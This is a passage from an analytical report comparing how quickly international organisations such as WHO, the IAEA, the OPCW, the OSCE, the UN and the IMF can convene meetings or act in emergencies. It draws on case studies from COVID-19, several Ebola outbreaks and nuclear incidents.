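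States have used this procedure twice. On 30 June 1997 Cuba asked for a meeting, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the parties met on 25 August. On 29 June 2022 Russia asked for one about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, and it opened on 26 August. Both meetings opened near the end of the 60 days allowed. In each case one side of the dispute was also a depositary, with a part in arranging the meeting.

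The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states from North America to Central Asia, sets a higher threshold but much shorter deadlines. Foreign ministers adopted its emergency mechanism in Berlin in June 1991, when the OSCE was still a conference. A state that sees a serious emergency developing first asks the state concerned for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the answer does not settle the matter, the state that asked can request an emergency meeting, which twelve other states must second within 48 hours. The chair then notifies all participating states, and the meeting opens between 48 hours and three days later.

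If every step takes its maximum time, a week passes between the first question and the meeting. The OSCE normally decides by consensus, but emergency meetings are an exception, so the state under suspicion cannot block one. States first used the mechanism within weeks of its creation, over the fighting in Yugoslavia. The requesting state and its twelve seconders then made up 37% of the 35 participating states. They would now make up 23%, so the fixed threshold has become easier to meet as the OSCE has grown. ICAO's threshold is a percentage, so meeting it now takes more states.

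### The rules side by side

The table lists the main ways to call a special session. The deadlines run from a valid request, so they don't include the time spent gathering support when many states have to agree.

| Meeting | Who can require it | Minimum notice | Latest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Chairman, Director General or any Board member; any IAEA member on urgent inspection matters | 72 hours, which the chairman can waive | No general deadline; 48 hours if the General Conference refers a matter back |
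| OPCW Executive Council | Chairman, Director-General or any council member; any party on compliance concerns | 72 hours, unless the convention requires less | No general deadline; 12 hours for a challenge inspection |
| UN General Assembly, emergency special session | Nine members of the Security Council, or a majority of UN members | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| OSCE emergency meeting | One state with 12 seconders | 48 hours | 3 days after the chair's notice |
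| UN General Assembly, special session | Security Council, or a majority of UN members | 14 days or 10 days | 15 days |
| WHO Executive Board | Ten members jointly; Director-General with the chairman for urgent events | None set | 30 days for a members' request |
| OPCW Conference | Executive Council, or one-third of members | 21 days | 30 days |
| Biological weapons consultative meeting | Any party | None set | 60 days |
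| IAEA General Conference | Board, or a majority of members | 30 days | 90 days |

Some meetings are easy to call but slow to open. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, one state can call a meeting but may wait two months for it. An emergency session of the General Assembly needs far more support, but it opens within a day of getting it. One state can also call a meeting of the IAEA or OPCW council, and these meet at short notice.

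### Low and high thresholds

Letting a single state call a meeting protects states whose concerns the majority would rather ignore, but it also lets a state call one largely for publicity. Russia's 2022 request shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Russia alleged that laboratories in Ukraine were part of a military biological programme, which Ukraine and the United States denied. The consultative meeting ended without consensus. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, and in November only China voted with it. Many governments regarded the whole exercise as propaganda for the war. But a state with a genuine suspicion would have taken the same steps, so a rule that blocked Russia's request might also have blocked a genuine one.

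One state was enough to call a meeting under both the chemical and biological weapons systems, but neither has had an excessive number. The December 2024 meeting on Syria was the OPCW council's sixty-sixth outside its regular sessions, an average of about two and a half a year over the 27 years since the organisation opened. The biological weapons procedure has produced two meetings in more than three decades. These totals don't show how many of the meetings were useful, and a consultative meeting that can decide only by consensus may not be worth calling often.

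Meetings called for publicity take up the time of ambassadors and interpreters, and may lead governments to take later requests less seriously. Several rules limit this harm. IAEA Board meetings are private unless the Board decides otherwise, which makes them less useful for publicity, although governments can still publish their own statements. Even "open" meetings of the OPCW council admit only delegates of other member states as observers. Both councils can normally remove an item from the agenda. A state that can call a meeting alone still needs the usual majority to get a decision, as was the case at the IAEA Board's special sessions on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

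High thresholds reduce the number of unwanted meetings but make delay easy. Under the United Nations' rules, only states that reply in favour count towards the majority, so a government's silence has the same effect as an objection. If a body has n members and k of them must agree to a session, then n − k + 1 members can prevent one by doing nothing. That would take 97 states in the General Assembly, 129 in the OPCW's Conference and all 35 members of the IAEA Board.

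A request for a special session can fail because governments reply too slowly, even if most of them support it. Suppose that 60% of UN members favour a session, but only 80% of governments on each side reply within the 30 days. The Secretary-General would then have agreement from 48% of the membership, and the request would fail. At the OPCW, where one-third is enough, the same replies would succeed.

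A second way to call a meeting reduces this risk. The IAEA's Board and the OPCW's council can each summon their organisation's plenary body without canvassing every member, and nine votes in the Security Council can do the same for the General Assembly. But this works only if the smaller body is willing. If a majority of the IAEA Board were unwilling, other members would have to use the 30-day canvass and then wait up to 90 days.

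Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single party can request a challenge inspection, and the council then has 12 hours to meet and decide whether to stop it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, vote to block it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

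## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the main international alarm for infectious disease. The decision does not require a meeting of governments, but the Director-General normally first takes advice from a group of outside experts called an Emergency Committee. In May 2026, for the first time, a Director-General declared a PHEIC before the committee met, acting on an Ebola epidemic two days before the meeting.

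The International Health Regulations set out the procedure for declaring an emergency. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO member states are represented, rewrote them in 2005 after the 2003 SARS outbreak. By the end of 2025, 197 states were parties. The Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that threatens public health in other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

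### Reporting an outbreak

The process begins in the state where the outbreak occurs, whose national authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment.

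The two deadlines add up to 72 hours, but they start only when a report reaches the national authorities, and a virus can circulate in a remote district for weeks before that happens.

WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as those from the press or laboratories. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state must send a first reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours. Other governments that find imported or exported cases should tell WHO within 24 hours if they can. If a state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments.

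WHO normally can't share a state's notification with other governments until one of several conditions is met, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of a PHEIC. This protection gives governments a reason to report early, but it also means other countries may learn the details late.

### The Director-General and the Emergency Committee

If the Director-General thinks that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), he or she consults the state concerned. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what measures to recommend. If the two sides can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also considers whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General then decides, and the state cannot veto the decision.

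The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a standing roster, based on the expertise the event requires. They should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state can present its case to the committee but can't ask for a postponement to do so. The committee can meet by video or email, and its governing articles set no notice period or quorum. This makes it much easier to convene than the councils of the IAEA or the OPCW.

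The committee only advises the Director-General, who must also consider information from the state, the four-question assessment, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic. The table shows who must act at each step and how long they have.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent report | The state | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO of a possible PHEIC | The state | 24 hours after the assessment |
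| Answer a request for verification | The state | 24 hours |
| Try to agree on whether the event is a PHEIC | Director-General and the state | 48 hours |
| Convene the Emergency Committee | Director-General | None |
| Declare a PHEIC | Director-General | None |
| Renew temporary recommendations | Director-General | 3 months |

The Director-General can act within hours or wait for months without breaking a deadline, so the speed of a declaration depends far more on the Director-General's judgement than on any schedule.

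### Temporary recommendations and periodic review

After a declaration, the Director-General issues non-binding temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. These expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time after consulting the committee. In practice, the committee for each emergency therefore meets about every three months.

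Temporary recommendations can't continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Director-General declared the 2026 Ebola emergency on 17 May, the day before that year's Assembly was due to open, so the 2026 Assembly counts as the first and the recommendations can last only until the 2027 Assembly. If the declaration had come a week or so later, after the Assembly had closed, they could have lasted until 2028. For longer-lasting risks, WHO can issue standing recommendations, with advice from a different expert committee.

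### What the 2024 amendments changed

The World Health Assembly amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The best-known change is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

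- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It calls for rapid, equitable and closer international action that involves all of government and society.

The Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full to declare a pandemic emergency, because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions. The procedure is the same as for a PHEIC. The Director-General first decides whether an event is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

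The new level does little to speed up the first alarm because it sits above a PHEIC. The Director-General can use it only after making the hardest decision, which is whether to declare a PHEIC at all. During COVID-19 the Emergency Committee complained that it could only answer yes or no to that question. An intermediate warning might have helped. In the negotiations, states considered an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed WHO's recommendations, but they rejected it.

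The higher level also has limited practical consequences. The provisions on temporary recommendations and access to medical products apply to every PHEIC, whether or not it is a pandemic emergency. The amendments gave WHO a more explicit duty to help states obtain vaccines, medicines and tests during either kind of emergency, but left the 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines unchanged.

The amendments also created a committee of all the states parties to help them carry out the Regulations. It must meet at least once every two years and can only consult and assist, so it has no part in declaring an emergency. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada, have rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. In the meantime, the new level, a pandemic emergency, would have no legal standing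 for the states that rejected it.

### The Executive Board's standing committee

Governments also wanted a quicker way to discuss an emergency once the Director-General had declared it. In May 2022 WHO's Executive Board created a Standing Committee on Health Emergency Prevention, Preparedness and Response. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Greenlights New Emergencies Committee*, the committee could convene within 24 hours of a PHEIC declaration and would link the Director-General and member states. The full Board can take up to 30 days to meet when its members request a meeting.

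The 24 hours start when the emergency is declared, so the standing committee can't speed up the declaration. Under a WHO paper on the committee's working methods, these extraordinary meetings are limited to the emergency at hand and would consist of a briefing followed by a discussion. The committee advises the Director-General through the Board, which may have to hold its own special session.

At the Board's meeting in February 2025, some governments had reservations about extending the committee's mandate beyond May of that year. Canada argued that the committee had not fulfilled its potential between emergencies, according to the Third World Network, which follows WHO negotiations.

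### COVID-19

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had reported 571 cases, but its members could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The committee met again on 30 January and advised the Director-General to declare one, which he did the same day. By then China had 7,736 confirmed cases.

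Taking the interval as seven days, from 23 to 30 January, the growth in reported cases was:

growth factor = 7,736 / 571 = 13.5

doubling time = 7 × ln 2 / ln 13.5 = 1.9 days

If the interval is eight days, counted from the start of the first meeting, the doubling time is 2.1 days. Either figure would be extraordinarily fast for a respiratory virus, and neither is a reliable measure of how quickly people were infecting one another. Confirmed cases are infections multiplied by the share of them that laboratories have detected, so:

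growth in confirmed cases = growth in infections × growth in the share detected

In January 2020 laboratories had been testing for the virus for at most a few weeks. They were expanding their capacity and working through samples from people who had fallen ill earlier. If infections were doubling every six days, they would have grown by a factor of 2.2 in a week, and a sixfold rise in the share detected would account for the rest of the increase. The two totals alone are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Confirmed cases can also understate growth, because they level off when laboratories reach their limit, even if infections keep rising.

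Even if infections doubled only every six days, a week's delay meant more than twice as many. At its first meeting, the committee had already found that the virus was passing between people. It changed its advice a week later because of a significant number of additional cases in other countries.

An earlier declaration might have made little difference, because many governments were slow to act on the actual one. Much of Europe and North America introduced its strictest measures only in March. On 11 March, 41 days after declaring the PHEIC, the Director-General described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time, but it drew far more public attention than the PHEIC declaration had. The new pandemic emergency level gives the Director-General a formal way to issue a similar warning.

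### Studies of delay and consistency

Slow responses to outbreaks were a problem well before COVID-19. Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared the causes of delay in three earlier PHEICs: H1N1 influenza in 2009, Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and Zika in 2016. They found that slow international mobilisation after detection (D) caused more delay than poor surveillance during it.

The West African Ebola outbreak is the clearest example of the Emergency Committee meeting late when no notice period or calendar prevented an earlier meeting. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, but the committee did not meet until August. The Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement.

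Hoffman and Silverberg also considered seven hypotheses about why some responses are faster than others. The three outbreaks were consistent with faster responses when a disease is new, when an outbreak does not coincide with holidays and when US citizens are infected. The cases did not support the idea that responses are faster when outbreaks are more severe or threaten more people. Three cases are too few to establish any of these explanations, but they suggest some for others to test.

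Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined the reasons that Emergency Committees gave for their advice in 66 statements, from the H1N1 pandemic to the first days of COVID-19. They found that the committees often failed to explain which PHEIC criteria an event had met.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) extended this work to 101 statements that ten committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher coded the content of every statement by hand, and the full team then agreed on the main themes.

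The study confirmed that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. The H1N1 committee advised a declaration at its first meeting, despite gaps in the evidence. The committee on MERS, another respiratory disease, advised against one, partly because it did not consider transmission between people established. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee did not recommend a PHEIC at first, although it had evidence of such transmission.

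The committee on the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declined to recommend a PHEIC at three meetings. At the third, it accepted that cases in Uganda were international spread but did not think that formal recommendations would improve the response. A month later, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people, it recommended a declaration. One of its reasons, that a declaration would draw the world's attention, is not among the criteria for a PHEIC.

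Committees have explained themselves more fully since COVID-19. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before the pandemic and 2,992 afterwards. In 2022 the committee on mpox became the first to discuss all three parts of the definition of a PHEIC in detail. It advised against declaring one, but the Director-General did so after its second meeting. This was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee.

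Longer statements don't necessarily mean more consistent decisions. They record the reasons a committee chose to publish, which may differ from the ones that persuaded its members. A second coder might also have grouped the themes differently. The examples still show that committees have given different advice on similar facts, which makes it hard for governments to predict when the WHO will declare an emergency. Loose criteria can cause delay, as in the Congo, but they also let a committee act on incomplete evidence, as it did over H1N1.

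### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

The first large test of the amended Regulations was an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus that began in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus.

| 2026 | Event | Days since WHO's first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | First suspected patient identified so far falls ill | −11 |
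| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness | 0 |
| 13 May | Response team investigates in the affected area | 8 |
| 15 May | Laboratory confirms the virus; both countries announce outbreaks | 10 |
| 17 May | Director-General declares a PHEIC | 12 |
| 19 May | Emergency Committee meets for the first time | 14 |
| 22 May | First temporary recommendations | 17 |
| 18 August | Second committee meeting | 105 |
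| 24 August | New temporary recommendations | 111 |
| 17 November | Third committee meeting | 196 |
| 18 November | Director-General keeps the PHEIC in place | 197 |
| 27 November | WHO announces updated recommendations | 206 |

The alert of 5 May concerned an illness that had killed four health workers within four days, according to an outbreak notice from WHO (2026). The alert was not a formal notification under the Regulations, and WHO was still seeking one from both countries' focal points when it published the notice in mid-May. WHO declared the emergency without waiting for a formal notification.

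Detection took much longer than the decision. Three weeks passed between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation. A provincial laboratory tested 20 early samples with a standard Ebola test and found nothing, because its machine can't detect Bundibugyo virus. Scientists at the national laboratory in Kinshasa then identified it. Fighting in Ituri also made it harder to move investigators and samples. The virus may have been spreading well before April. CARNET's *2026 Ebola epidemic*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, dates the first human infection to January or February, though that estimate is less certain than the laboratory dates.

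The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) two days after the laboratory confirmed the Bundibugyo virus. Ituri then had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more people had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, with no apparent link between them. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros argued that these figures pointed to a much larger outbreak than had been detected. He also determined that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

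At a briefing on 20 May (WHO, 2026), Tedros said he had acted because the need was urgent, after consulting both countries' health ministers. By then there were 51 confirmed cases in the Congo and almost 600 suspected ones. Uganda had already postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, and WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund. WHO published the formal recommendations two days later in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee had agreed with Tedros on both levels of alarm.

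By the second meeting, the epidemic had grown to about 5,000 reported cases in the Congo, and the true number of infections may have been three or four times higher, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had recorded no new cases since 16 July, but the committee found that basic measures in the Congo, such as tracing contacts and isolating patients, had not consistently reached enough people to stop transmission. It blamed insecurity, a loss of public trust and weak coordination, among other problems.

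The November edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counts 11,613 confirmed cases in the Congo by 17 November, about twice the 5,794 cases in the August edition, and 5,678 deaths. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases. After the third committee meeting, Tedros kept the PHEIC in place, and on 27 November WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations that called for better security and faster research.

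### Whether the new rules made WHO faster

WHO declared the 2026 emergency 12 days after its first alert. It took 30 days for COVID-19 and 138 days for West Africa, counting from WHO's announcement of that outbreak. In the Congo in 2018–2019, the declaration came 350 days after the government announced the outbreak. By these measures, WHO acted unusually quickly in 2026. The comparison is rough, since doctors already knew how dangerous Ebola was, whereas COVID-19 was a new disease.

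The 2024 amendments contributed little to this. Tedros relied on Article 12 of the Regulations, under which the Director-General and the affected states can agree that an event is a PHEIC and then ask the committee what to recommend. That provision dates from 2005, and the amendments made only minor changes to its wording. Another part of the article requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether an event is a PHEIC, which could suggest that the committee should meet first. Because the committee agreed with Tedros on 19 May, nobody had to settle whether it should have met before he decided.

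Acting before the committee met saved about two days, assuming the committee could not have met sooner. That was little compared with the other delays. Detection had taken at least three weeks, and six months after the declaration the response still hadn't stopped the virus. This differs from the pattern Hoffman and Silverberg described. In 2026, poor surveillance caused a longer delay than the decision to raise the alarm, and the longest delay came in carrying out the measures.

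The committee held its second meeting 91 days after its first, and its third 91 days after that. The temporary recommendations issued on 22 May were due to expire on 22 August, so a meeting in mid-August suited the legal deadline. The Director-General could have called the committee back earlier, as reported cases climbed from hundreds to thousands. It is doubtful that an extra meeting would have helped, since the committee's main complaint in August was that people were not carrying out known measures on a large enough scale.

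### The case for caution

A declaration can do harm even if it is justified. Governments may respond by closing borders or cancelling flights, which hurts the affected country's economy and can make it harder to bring in staff and supplies. In its 2026 advice, WHO opposed all such restrictions and warned that they push travellers towards unmonitored crossings, where health workers can't screen them. If honest reporting leads to lost trade, the next government to find an outbreak may also be tempted to hide it.

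WHO can advise against this reaction, but its recommendations are not binding. Worsnop and colleagues reviewed committee statements from 2009 to 2023 and found that their recommendations on travel and trade were often difficult to interpret.

If WHO declares emergencies that turn out to be minor, governments may also take later declarations less seriously. That risk gives a committee a reason to wait for better evidence, especially when a disease is new and nobody knows how severe it is.

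The reply is that waiting is usually more expensive, since an epidemic grows while the experts deliberate. Suppose that p is the probability that an outbreak will become serious, L is the extra harm from a late declaration and F is the cost of a false alarm. An early declaration has the lower expected cost when:

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + L)

If a late alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, it makes sense for the committee to declare an emergency once the probability of a serious outbreak exceeds 10%. Most of its alarms could then prove unnecessary.

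This argument depends on governments using the time they gain. If they do little after an early declaration, L is small and the threshold for declaring an emergency should be higher. The same is true if frequent false alarms make governments less responsive. Temporary recommendations expire after three months, which limits the harm from a mistaken declaration, but the expiry does not apply to border closures or trade bans that governments have imposed on their own.

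## Acting without calling a meeting

Governments can decide in advance what will happen in an emergency. WHO's Director-General could declare the 2026 Ebola emergency without a meeting because member states had agreed to that power in 2005. Other treaties impose duties that apply automatically, or let a measure go ahead unless members vote to stop it. Some bodies can decide in writing, or leave urgent decisions to officials or to a board that is always in session. All of these arrangements can shorten the request stage (R) and the notice period (N), and some also shorten deliberation (V).

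### Early notification of nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout. Five months later, governments met in the first special session of the IAEA's General Conference and adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force, which it did on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

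A state that has an accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that the release may affect what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows that could help those countries protect people, such as the cause, the composition and height of the release, and the weather forecast. The IAEA passes the notification on to the parties, its own members and any other state at risk. Every party must have a contact point that is available at all times, and so must the IAEA. Nobody has to request a meeting or approve the warning, so the time to a response falls to detection and implementation:

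T = D + I

The main weakness is the threshold for reporting. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another state. The government responsible for the accident makes that judgement first, and the convention sets no radiation level for it to use. The convention also does not define "forthwith" in hours, whereas the International Health Regulations give states 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing an outbreak.

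For other nuclear accidents, states "may" notify but don't have to. The duty to notify covers facilities and activities ranging from power reactors to radioactive power sources in satellites, but the list doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so an accident with a warhead would fall under the voluntary clause. If a state believes its neighbour hid an accident, the two must consult for up to a year before either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and parties can opt out of both.

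The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre handles these warnings and can start work on its own. The Centre was already operating when the Board met on 2 March 2026 to discuss military attacks on Iran, according to the Director General's opening statement (IAEA, 2026). A team was collecting information, and a regional network of safety monitors was on alert. Countries bordering Iran had detected no unusual radiation, and the IAEA had no sign of damage to Iran's nuclear installations.

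But Iran's nuclear regulator had not replied to the Centre. A contact point is of little use if war cuts its communications or its government chooses not to answer. The convention also refers only to accidents, so states could dispute whether it covers a reactor bombed by an enemy. As in 1986, detectors in other countries had to supply some of the missing information.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting one state start the inspection process. Under Article IX, a party sends its request to the OPCW's council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General immediately checks that the request contains the required details and starts preparing the inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive at its border.

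An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Its opponents therefore have to gather the votes, a task that usually falls to a proposal's supporters. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the vote, and the council may not delay the inspectors while it discusses the matter. The table compares the three-quarters rule with requiring a two-thirds majority to approve an inspection, as the council does for other decisions of substance.

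| | If the council had to approve inspections | Under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for the inspection to go ahead | 28 of 41 in favour | None |
| What stops it | 14 members withholding their support | 31 members voting against it |
| Effect of an absence or abstention | Helps the accused state | Helps the accuser |

Suppose that 35 members consider a request abusive, but five of them are still waiting for instructions from their capitals when the 12 hours run out. Only 30 can vote against the inspection, one short of the 31 needed to stop it, so it goes ahead. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, but the threshold is still 31 because it is a share of all members. The inspection would then proceed if nine of the 39 did not vote.

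The default covers only the inspection. After the inspectors report, the council considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure. Any further substantive measure needs the usual two-thirds majority. If the council finds abuse, it must also consider whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

Despite the 12-hour deadlines, inspectors might not get into the site until five days after the accused state is warned. The state gets 12 hours' warning before they reach its border, and the convention's verification annex then gives it up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of this time, but a government might still have long enough to clean a small laboratory.

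In the convention's first 28 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, so the default has never been tested in a real case. A request amounts to a formal accusation, and the accuser has to provide information to support it, which may expose intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It can also respond with a request of its own.

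States also have less confrontational options. The convention urges them to consult first, and a party can ask the council to obtain an explanation from another party. This takes at most 12 days, since the council must forward the question within 24 hours, the other state has ten days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass on the reply. If doubts remain 60 days after the request, or if they seem urgent, the party can ask for a special session of the Conference.

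Governments have often preferred arrangements that the state concerned accepts. In 2014, with Syria's agreement, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission to look into alleged chemical attacks there. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom invited OPCW experts into the country to identify the poison.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter violations, though no one can count how many it has prevented. However, the longer states go without requesting one, the more the first request will seem like an escalation. The convention made it easy to assemble the votes but did little to reduce the political risk of requesting an inspection.

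### Written decisions and silence procedures

A body can also decide without meeting by having its members vote in writing. Under a silence procedure, the chair instead sends members a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless one of them objects in time.

The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure when the pandemic prevented it from meeting in person. On 27 March 2020, decision 74/544 authorised its president to circulate draft decisions and give members at least 72 hours to object. If nobody objected, the draft would count as adopted, and the Assembly would take note of it once meetings could resume. On 2 April the Assembly used the procedure to adopt a resolution calling for global solidarity against COVID-19.

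A rival Russian draft, which also criticised unilateral sanctions, failed under the same silence procedure. The United States and Ukraine were among those that objected, but any one member's objection would have been enough. On 11 September, the Assembly put a broad COVID-19 resolution to a vote and passed it by 169 votes to 2. Either opponent could have blocked it under the silence procedure.

Both a silence procedure and a challenge inspection treat inaction as consent. They differ in how many members it takes to stop a proposal, which is one of 193 in the General Assembly and 31 of 41 in the OPCW's council. If each of n members has a probability q of objecting, and they decide independently, the chance that a proposal survives is:

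P = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass 70% of the time in a body of 35, the size of the IAEA Board, but only 14% of the time among 193 members. In practice, governments influence one another and tend to object to the same texts, so the true chance of passing would be higher for the same individual chance of objection. The calculation still shows why silence procedures suit small bodies, or texts that members have already negotiated.

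While the pandemic kept the Security Council from meeting in person in 2020, its members voted by email and had 24 hours to vote on each draft resolution. They adopted the first four on 30 March. An ordinary majority could pass a resolution, but each permanent member kept its veto. The Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire on 23 March, but the Council did not adopt a resolution supporting one until 1 July, 100 days later. The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the World Health Organization, which voting by email couldn't settle.

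Many councils do not regularly use a written procedure to make decisions without meeting. ICAO's Council can approve some proposals in writing, but under the IAEA Board's rules, governors vote by show of hands or roll call. A written procedure is most useful if members agree on it before an emergency. The UN General Assembly had to improvise one, and could do so only because no member objected.

### Emergency lending at the IMF

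Finance ministries often have only days to prevent a currency or banking crisis from spreading. The IMF's Executive Board is always in session, so nobody has to call its members to Washington. But negotiating conditions with the borrower and preparing the papers slow down an ordinary loan. In September 1995, some months after a financial crisis in Mexico, the Board agreed on a faster procedure, the Emergency Financing Mechanism. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (1995) describes how it works.

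1. The IMF's management judges that a member faces an exceptional threat to its financial stability. It immediately tells the Board that it intends to use the procedure and gives its reasons.
2. Staff send the Board a short report on the country's economy as soon as they can. They begin negotiations with the government at once, and brief the Board regularly so that directors can comment on the terms.
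3. After reaching an agreement, staff aim to circulate the loan documents within five days.
4. The Board can vote as soon as 48 to 72 hours later.
5. Staff closely monitor the results, and a full review normally follows within one to two months.

The briefings let the Board deliberate during the negotiations, so directors already know most of the terms when the papers arrive. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, said a programme had to be ready in two weeks at most (IMF, 2008). If negotiations took the full two weeks and staff needed five days to circulate the documents, the Board could vote about three weeks after the talks began.

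The IMF had used the procedure six times by then, lending to the Philippines, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Turkey in 2001 and Georgia in 2008. The best-known later case is Greece. On 2 May 2010 the IMF announced that its staff had agreed on a €30 billion loan, alongside €80 billion from euro-area governments, and the Board approved it on 9 May (IMF, 2010). The loan was more than 3,200% of Greece's quota, its financial stake in the Fund, with about €5.5 billion available immediately (IMF, 2010).

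The procedure depends heavily on management's judgement. In 1995 some directors worried that it had no objective criteria for an emergency, while others replied that nobody could define an emergency in advance. Some directors wanted to reserve the procedure for crises that threatened other countries, but most thought this too restrictive. The borrowing government must also be ready to negotiate at once and usually has to take some measures before the vote. A government with a poor record of cooperation may therefore wait longer, even if its need is greater.

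The Board can still refuse a loan, but refusing becomes harder as the process advances. By the time it voted on Greece, European governments had announced a joint package of €110 billion. A vote against the IMF's share could have set off the panic that the loan was supposed to prevent.

For smaller needs, the IMF can skip most of the negotiation. Through its Rapid Financing Instrument and Rapid Credit Facility, it lends in a single payment, with basic safeguards but no conditions to meet afterwards, according to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation. The IMF raised the limits on these loans during the pandemic and used them to help more than 80 countries.

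The World Bank relies more on agreements made in advance. According to the Center for Global Development's *IFI Emergency Finance* (2026), 52 countries had pre-approved credit lines with the Bank by early September 2026. Another arrangement, available to 62 countries, lets them redirect up to 10% of the undrawn balance of their existing loans. Countries can get these funds quickly because most of the deliberation took place before the crisis. But the amounts are limited to what the Bank approved beforehand, which may be too little for a large shock.

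### Powers that outlast the crisis

Fast procedures give officials or powerful states more freedom to act, which they may not want to give up. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues that international organisations sometimes take on new powers abruptly in a crisis and then tend to keep them. They justify the change as necessary, but it weakens either the checks on decision-makers or the rights of those who must obey. Unlike the gradual "mission creep" that earlier researchers had studied, this happens quickly and in public, often with the support of the most powerful members.

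His first case is the Security Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Less than three weeks later, without public debate, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. Until then the Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, and new general rules had needed each state's consent. Some of the new obligations came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of UN members had joined. The Council used the same method in 2004 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and in 2014 and 2017 against foreign fighters.

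The second example is WHO's response to the SARS epidemic of 2003. WHO's rules allowed its secretariat to publish only information that member states had approved. The secretariat nevertheless advised travellers to avoid ten areas in Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, without their governments' consent. It also publicly criticised China for its handling of the outbreak. Two years later the World Health Assembly wrote similar powers into the International Health Regulations.

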